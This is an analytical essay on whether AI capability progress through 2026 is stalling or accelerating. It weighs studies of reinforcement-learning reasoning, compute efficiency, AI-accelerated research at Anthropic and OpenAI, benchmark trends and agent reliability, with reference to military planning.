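Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University in Beijing questioned whether this training teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts.

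Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved on another test, and found that it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more likely but does not create it, and that it can make some correct solutions so rare that the model loses them.

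Later work has found exceptions to this conclusion. Cheng and colleagues also found that training most often improved performance on one attempt and worsened it on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task that their base model rarely solved, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 samples from the base model. Sixteen samples are too few to prove that the base model could never have found those strategies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if it presents the problems in a suitable order.

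All these experiments used models far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, and Cheng's team trained theirs for only 200 steps, so the results are better evidence about the method than about its limits at full scale. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce abilities that the base model lacks.

Even their pessimistic reading is partly good news for military use. An officer can't use a model that gives one right answer in 256 unless something identifies the right one, so making right answers common instead of rare is progress. The loss of unusual solutions is more worrying. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics could make a model worse at other subjects, and that two models trained on the same problems often changed in opposite directions. Intensive training on known scenarios may make an armed force's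 model more dependable in those scenarios but less resourceful in a new one.

### What longer reasoning costs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it predicts each step from the prompt and the earlier steps. This lets it divide a problem into parts, try an approach and go back when the approach fails. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and choose the most common answer, or the one that passes a check.

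Generating each token takes roughly two floating-point operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token reply. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many operations, and at 100 tokens a second the user waits more than eight minutes. Dividing the reasoning among parallel attempts would shorten the wait but not reduce the compute.

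The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compared how much a model can learn from each unit of compute. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, and at Chinchilla's calculated loss of 1.97, each token carries about 2.8 bits of information that the model did not predict. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens to receive a single reward of 0 or 1, which carries at most one bit, or about 28,000 times less information per token. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the reward carries 0.08 bits on average. Ord estimated that the overall drop in efficiency is between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

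A bit from the reward is more useful than most bits from pre-training, however, because it shows whether the model solved the problem. Most pre-training bits only record which of several equivalent words an author happened to choose. Reinforcement learning would hardly have worked with so little compute if both kinds of bit were equally useful. Ord's calculation explains why the method needs so much compute per bit, but it can't be used to predict how much the method will achieve.

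In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's published o1 results that a hundredfold increase in inference compute improved the model's mathematics scores as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord interprets this to mean that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from enabling models to use longer reasoning. If so, the recurring cost of reasoning would be harder to avoid.

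Epoch argues that this burden is temporary because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. In 2025 it found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Prices are an imperfect measure of cost because companies may cut their margins or sell at a loss. Still, if prices fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost $1 in three years. Ord and Epoch can both be right, because the newest abilities may keep getting more expensive while older ones get much cheaper.

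Armed forces will probably mind the cost less than most customers. A single cruise missile costs more than a million dollars, so $1,000 for a thorough check of a strike plan is trivial. The delay is a bigger problem, because eight minutes is fine for logistics but too long for missile defence. At the same speed, a drone in its last five seconds of flight could generate only about 500 tokens, and it would have to do so on its own small chip if jamming had cut its link to a data centre.

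### The same result with less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. If it improves threefold a year, a training run that takes 900 chips today will take 100 in two years. Published estimates differ so much that they support almost any forecast:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What stays fixed | Total after five years |
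|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues at Epoch (2024) | About 3 times | Loss on text | About 240 times |
| Later Epoch estimate (2025) | About 6 times | Combined benchmark scores | About 7,800 times |
| Scher (2025) | 16 to 60 times | A capability that another model has already reached | 1 million to 780 million times |

The estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text and found that the compute needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months. Estimates based on benchmark scores give a higher rate of progress, because those scores also improve when developers choose better data or add reinforcement learning. Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because later developers know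 that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one.

Scher's figures therefore indicate how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability will fall, while the lower estimates are a better guide to how quickly the frontier will advance. The catch-up rate matters to an armed force that wants to put today's best image recognition on a drone, but it is largely irrelevant to one that needs an ability no model yet has.

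Some of the gains may also be available only to large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the progress that Ho's team measured. They attributed most of the rest to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are older networks that read text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so small models have gained much less from it.

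Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size matters less than it did. In one of her examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released in 2023. The smaller model used about a fifth as much training compute, by the usual estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Hooker concludes that the relation between compute and performance is too unstable to support confident forecasts.

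Her examples show that size is a poor guide when comparing models from different years, but they don't show that extra size has stopped helping among models from the same year. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was better than its 8-billion-parameter version. Part of small models' quality also comes from large models, through distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could give a model new kinds of reasoning. If developers stopped training larger models, small ones would keep improving for some time but would eventually have no better models to learn from.

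### AI that speeds up AI research

The researchers who develop better algorithms now use AI. If it speeds up their work, they can produce better AI, which speeds up their work further. In their model of compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that this effect would be too small to make up for having fewer chips. Evidence from late 2026 makes that assumption less reliable.

The companies' own figures point to rapid change but rest on generous definitions. Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, and that it had used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, Help Net Security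 reported. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, then spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about this figure.

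The doubling depends on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. Employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

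Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly, but also a reason to appear safe.

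Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Before METR reported, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, because Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in compute. METR's data on unreleased models are the main reason to think that there is now more than one such data point.

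Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the published findings to argue that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from compute, whose growth had not accelerated, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Cotra's best guess was that AI makes Anthropic's researchers effectively about ten times faster.

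She warned that such gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her numbers also allow a more sceptical reading. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, doubling it again at the same ratio would take a hundred times the original labour. The next models would have to supply that increase, and their successors a larger one.

In theory, whether the loop sustains itself depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the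 last, and the loop fades unless companies keep adding chips.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and usually an optimist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that the industry may already need better AI just to maintain its pace. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

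Naam saw no sign of acceleration when he published this in September, and METR's November findings count against that part of his case. They don't refute his main claim, because a loop can double the pace of progress and then stop accelerating and stay at the new pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

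Even without a runaway loop, the doubled rate of progress matters to the claim about military plans. If the whole industry sustained it, the five years to 2031 would bring as much progress as ten years at the old rate. But METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning also works best, so it is weak evidence that AI is improving faster at recognising a disguised launcher or judging an unfamiliar enemy.

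### Whether AI needs a new architecture

Some leading researchers think that no amount of this will be enough. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that larger language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. It also describes the main evidence for his view, which is that machines need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes. The comparison ignores the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

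LeCun's alternative, JEPA, learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. A system of this kind could ignore the movement of leaves and keep track of the vehicle behind them. LeCun wants to combine it with a component that acts, so that a machine can predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Meta has used a version to control a robot that moved objects it had not seen in training. The result is promising, but Transformer notes that planning with such models is still limited to short, simple tasks.

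Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, holds a milder view. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He thinks new ideas are necessary but that compute still matters.

In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that there is "another new architecture to find", as large an advance on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM. Gary Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and reads it as an admission that scaling has failed. The quotation doesn't go that far, because Altman said that a better design probably exists, which is compatible with believing that the present one will keep improving. He also suggested using AI to help find the new architecture, so he evidently expects today's models to be useful enough to contribute.

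The argument that AI doesn't need a new architecture rests mostly on the record so far. *Transformer* presents the alternatives sympathetically but reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought large gains without replacing the transformer, and none of the proposed replacements has yet matched it as a general-purpose system. Language models might reach a given goal inefficiently before a more elegant design is ready. This argument is strong for the next few years but weaker for 2036, because a method can keep improving on tasks whose answers can be checked and still lack what LeCun thinks is missing.

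Whether a replacement for the transformer would refute the claim about "current techniques" depends on what that phrase covers. Suppose a successor such as JEPA made the military plans work. If the phrase means transformers trained mainly on text, the sceptics would have been right that the technique was inadequate, but wrong that the plans would fail. If it means deep learning, they would have been wrong about the technique too, because JEPA is also a many-layered network that learns by small adjustments to its parameters. The broader meaning is the fair one, since the original argument concerns deep learning. When the transformer replaced the LSTM, nobody concluded that deep learning had failed.

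The new design's name would also matter less than its behaviour. A JEPA model that made confident errors whenever an enemy changed tactics would not answer the mathematical objection. A neurosymbolic system, which combines a network with explicit logical rules, might remove such errors. If it did, it would support the premise that deep learning alone is inadequate, but the plans that depended on the new system would still succeed. Carafano's forecast applies only if neural networks remain the dominant technique, so it would still apply after a move to JEPA but might not after a move to neurosymbolic systems.

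Any such design would have to arrive early to help. Five years passed between the first paper on the transformer in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and weapons usually take longer to develop and test than chatbots. An architecture first published in 2028 could plausibly affect military systems by 2036, but one published in 2033 probably could not, unless AI has by then sped up engineering and testing as well as research.

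## What measurements since 2024 show about the pace of progress

None of the main public measures of AI capability shows a stall between 2024 and November 2026. The broadest index has risen steadily, and models have nearly mastered tests on which they scored close to zero about a year earlier. But inside OpenAI, AI agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Sceptics and optimists can therefore both cite recent data, and much of their disagreement is about which kind of task matters.

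### One scale for many tests

A benchmark, or standard test, usually measures progress only for a short time. While it is too hard, every model scores near zero, and once it is too easy, every model scores near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

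score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer calculates the values of C for each model, and of D and a for each benchmark, that best fit the formula to the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2. A model at 135 would score about 5%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 165 would score about 95%. If the best models gain 15 points a year, their score rises from 5% to 95% in two years, although they improve at a constant pace. A sudden jump on one test is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up, and scores flatten near 100% whether or not progress has stalled.

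Epoch scored GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that scores rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch later put the rise since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own index, which uses a different mix of public and internal tests, has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

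These figures rule out a stall up to September 2026. They show no slowdown and no clear acceleration among released models, although METR found a clear acceleration at Anthropic when it included unreleased models. One weakness of the index for military purposes is that it measures success on benchmarks, so it would keep rising even if models stopped improving at work that no benchmark covers.

### The measure that did stand still

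OpenAI recently published the pre-training loss of its models on text they had not seen, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes as a common measure of progress. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

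Anyone tracking only this series would have concluded in 2024 or 2025 that progress had stalled. But Epoch's index rose by more than 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 because OpenAI improved its models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The later fall in loss also suggests that pre-training could still improve models.

The series is less exact than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a possible cause, which is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Losses per token are not directly comparable when the tokens differ.

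### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon has an easier unit to understand. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

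Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and the model itself may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

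METR (2026) recalculated its estimates in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

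The choice of tasks affects these results considerably. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set of 170 tasks and 89 days with the new set. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Both sets show rapid growth, so the evidence against a stall is stronger than the evidence for any particular doubling time.

METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to find its limit. METR's David Rein called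 the measurement "extremely noisy". By May METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called any value above that unreliable. METR also says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models for lack of staff time.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects to how METR chose the people it timed, calling them a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. If they were slower than typical professionals, METR's horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same if they were slower by the same factor on every task. Witkin's objection therefore casts more doubt on how capable the models are than on how fast they are improving.

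On 20 November 2026, METR tried to raise the limit of what its tests could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did much worse at tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

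Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the models' failures. The failures show that the models' judgement currently lags behind their coding. METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to measure how fast judgement is improving.

### From near zero to nearly full marks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, counting the easier tiers, and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 42 of the 43, or 98%. The comparison is inexact because the two sets differ, but removing flawed problems can hardly explain a rise of more than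 90 percentage points.

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. A player enters a simple game-like world without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of these worlds. The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

GPT-6 Astra then received two scores on the same day in September. ARC Prize recorded 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can look up and what it keeps in memory. The second harness included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory during a long game. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that such differences, including whether a system has persistent memory, can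 change the results.

The standard score is the right one for comparing models, and a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is already remarkable. The higher score, which OpenAI announced, better indicates what the model can do with software adapted to it. A military contractor would also adapt the software to the model and the task. The contractor would then have to show that the whole system works, since a model's score with someone else's software could be more than 30 points too high or too low.

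ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence in these series against the strong claim that deep networks cannot handle anything outside their training data. It doesn't show that they can cope with a battlefield, because its game worlds are small, nobody is trying to deceive the player, and losing has no consequences.

Models still have room to improve on other tests. Astra scored 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which sets a variety of professional tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, in which models operate a computer, it scored 72.6% and took roughly half as long per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 65.7% about two months earlier, a solid gain but a less dramatic one than on FrontierMath.

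### Naam's comparison with real research work

The strongest recent evidence against extrapolating from benchmarks comes from AI companies' records of their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam published it on 21 November, the day after METR's update.

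METR has not measured every new model, so Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. For the best models of 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the companies' figures with estimates for the same models instead of the overall frontier, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He adds that the gap widened between June and October.

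OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, allows a rough check because it estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help. The first two rows of the table show these estimates. The last two rows apply METR's formula to them, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
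|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it barely grew in seven months. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. The last row matters more for a plan that needs a system to work nearly every time, but it is also the least certain, because it extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of about 15 minutes.

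The tasks were jobs that researchers chose to hand to agents, not a fixed test. OpenAI estimated how long each would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. It warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The trend would overstate progress if researchers have learned to delegate what agents do well, or understate it if they have begun to trust agents with harder work.

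One of the three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion, not a measurement, and it lies beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to close even the smaller gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, and he calls its redaction of METR's evidence irresponsible. To match the extrapolation, Anthropic's agents would need an 80% horizon on real work about 33 times as long as OpenAI's. At one doubling every four months, Anthropic would be about 20 months ahead, which is hard to believe when the two companies' released models score so similarly.

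The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is the most serious. If 15% of tasks were impossible because the data were missing or the idea was wrong, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With k equal to 1, this would shorten the 80% horizon by three-quarters and the 50% horizon by 30%. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, the agent could never reach 80%, however short the tasks. METR's original tasks avoided this problem because people had completed most of them.

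Naam's ratios therefore depend heavily on how many hopeless tasks researchers assigned, and they do not reliably show how much benchmarks overstate ability. His broader point still holds. Real work includes impossible and badly specified tasks, and an army will also sometimes ask its software for things that the available information cannot provide.

### Why tidy tasks are easier

METR does not claim that its horizons apply to all work. Its original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, several of which Witkin quotes. A program can score every task, so the tasks require little judgement about what a good result would be. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and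 that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a computer can check, so models probably improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Benchmarks can be accurate for those tasks and still be a poor guide to performance on others. War is very different from METR's test conditions because it involves an opponent, scarce resources and irreversible mistakes.

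OpenAI's results varied widely by type of work, and a single time horizon averages over these differences. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar also reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October.

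A task can be scored automatically and still be hard for AI models, as another METR experiment shows. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, so the score is simply the training time. They had cut it from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR started six AI models from an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

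METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best model was better value than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. GPT-6 Astra was not among the six models. The experiment still helps explain Naam's gap, because although the speedrun has a clear score, nobody knows in advance which idea will work. The human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

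Unreliable agents can still be very useful. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The survey is weak evidence of value because the researchers work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay for using them. It is also unclear how much agents speed up research. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several, but that agents' apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

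Researchers, and often intelligence analysts, can check an agent's result and try again. No one can do this for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, so the slow growth of the 80% horizon is more relevant to that use than the rapid growth of the 50% horizon.

### How soon a stall would show

A stall as defined here lasts several years, so if one began in late 2026, nobody could confirm it until about 2029. Some data series would show the first signs much earlier than others.

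| Series | Pace to late 2026 | What a stall would look like | When it would be noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | About 14 points a year | New models stay near 167 | After 6 to 12 months |
| METR's 50% horizon | Doubles about every four months | No growth on tasks well within the suite's range | After about a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly solved | Scores stay near 100%, as they also would without a stall | Never |
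| Newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Short record | Scores stick well below 100% through several releases | After about a year |
| OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours | About 3 percentage points a month | Success stays near 35% | After about six months, if delegation doesn't change |

A stall would show most clearly in Epoch's index. Six months without progress would leave the best model seven points below the trend, nearly the distance between o1 and GPT-5. A stall would take longer to show in the time horizon, even though it grows faster, because its error margins are so wide. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. After a year without progress, horizons would be about one-eighth as long as the trend predicts, a gap too large for noise to explain.

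Measured progress in released models could level off even while research continued, for example if safety concerns like those behind the pauses of 2026 led companies to withhold their best models for a year.

A slowdown would be harder to detect than a stall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If growth fell back to threefold, horizons after one year would be about a third as long as the faster trend implies, a difference within the error margin for Opus 4.6. With measurements no more precise than that, it would take about a year and a half to tell the two rates apart.

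## Errors in unfamiliar conditions and under attack

An AI system can keep getting better on average without becoming dependable in war. This is the sceptics' best argument, because it doesn't require progress to stall or even slow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in civilian work in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 the same tasks several times, reworded the instructions, made software tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but the combined reliability score rose only slightly. On GAIA, a test of open-ended office and web tasks, the reliability score barely rose.

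The tests included no deliberate attacks, and one of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks. War adds longer chains of decisions, conditions that nobody sampled and an enemy looking for mistakes. These cause different kinds of error, some much easier to reduce than others.

### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a twenty-step job succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the job. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.95% of the time, which means cutting the error rate per step to one-twentieth.

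The same arithmetic also produces rapid gains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising the success rate to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps.

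Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

In a half-life model, an AI's chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the task's length. The half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time, also called its 50% time horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of that length, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of around 12 hours, so the model implies horizons of about 1.8 hours at 90%, ten minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%.

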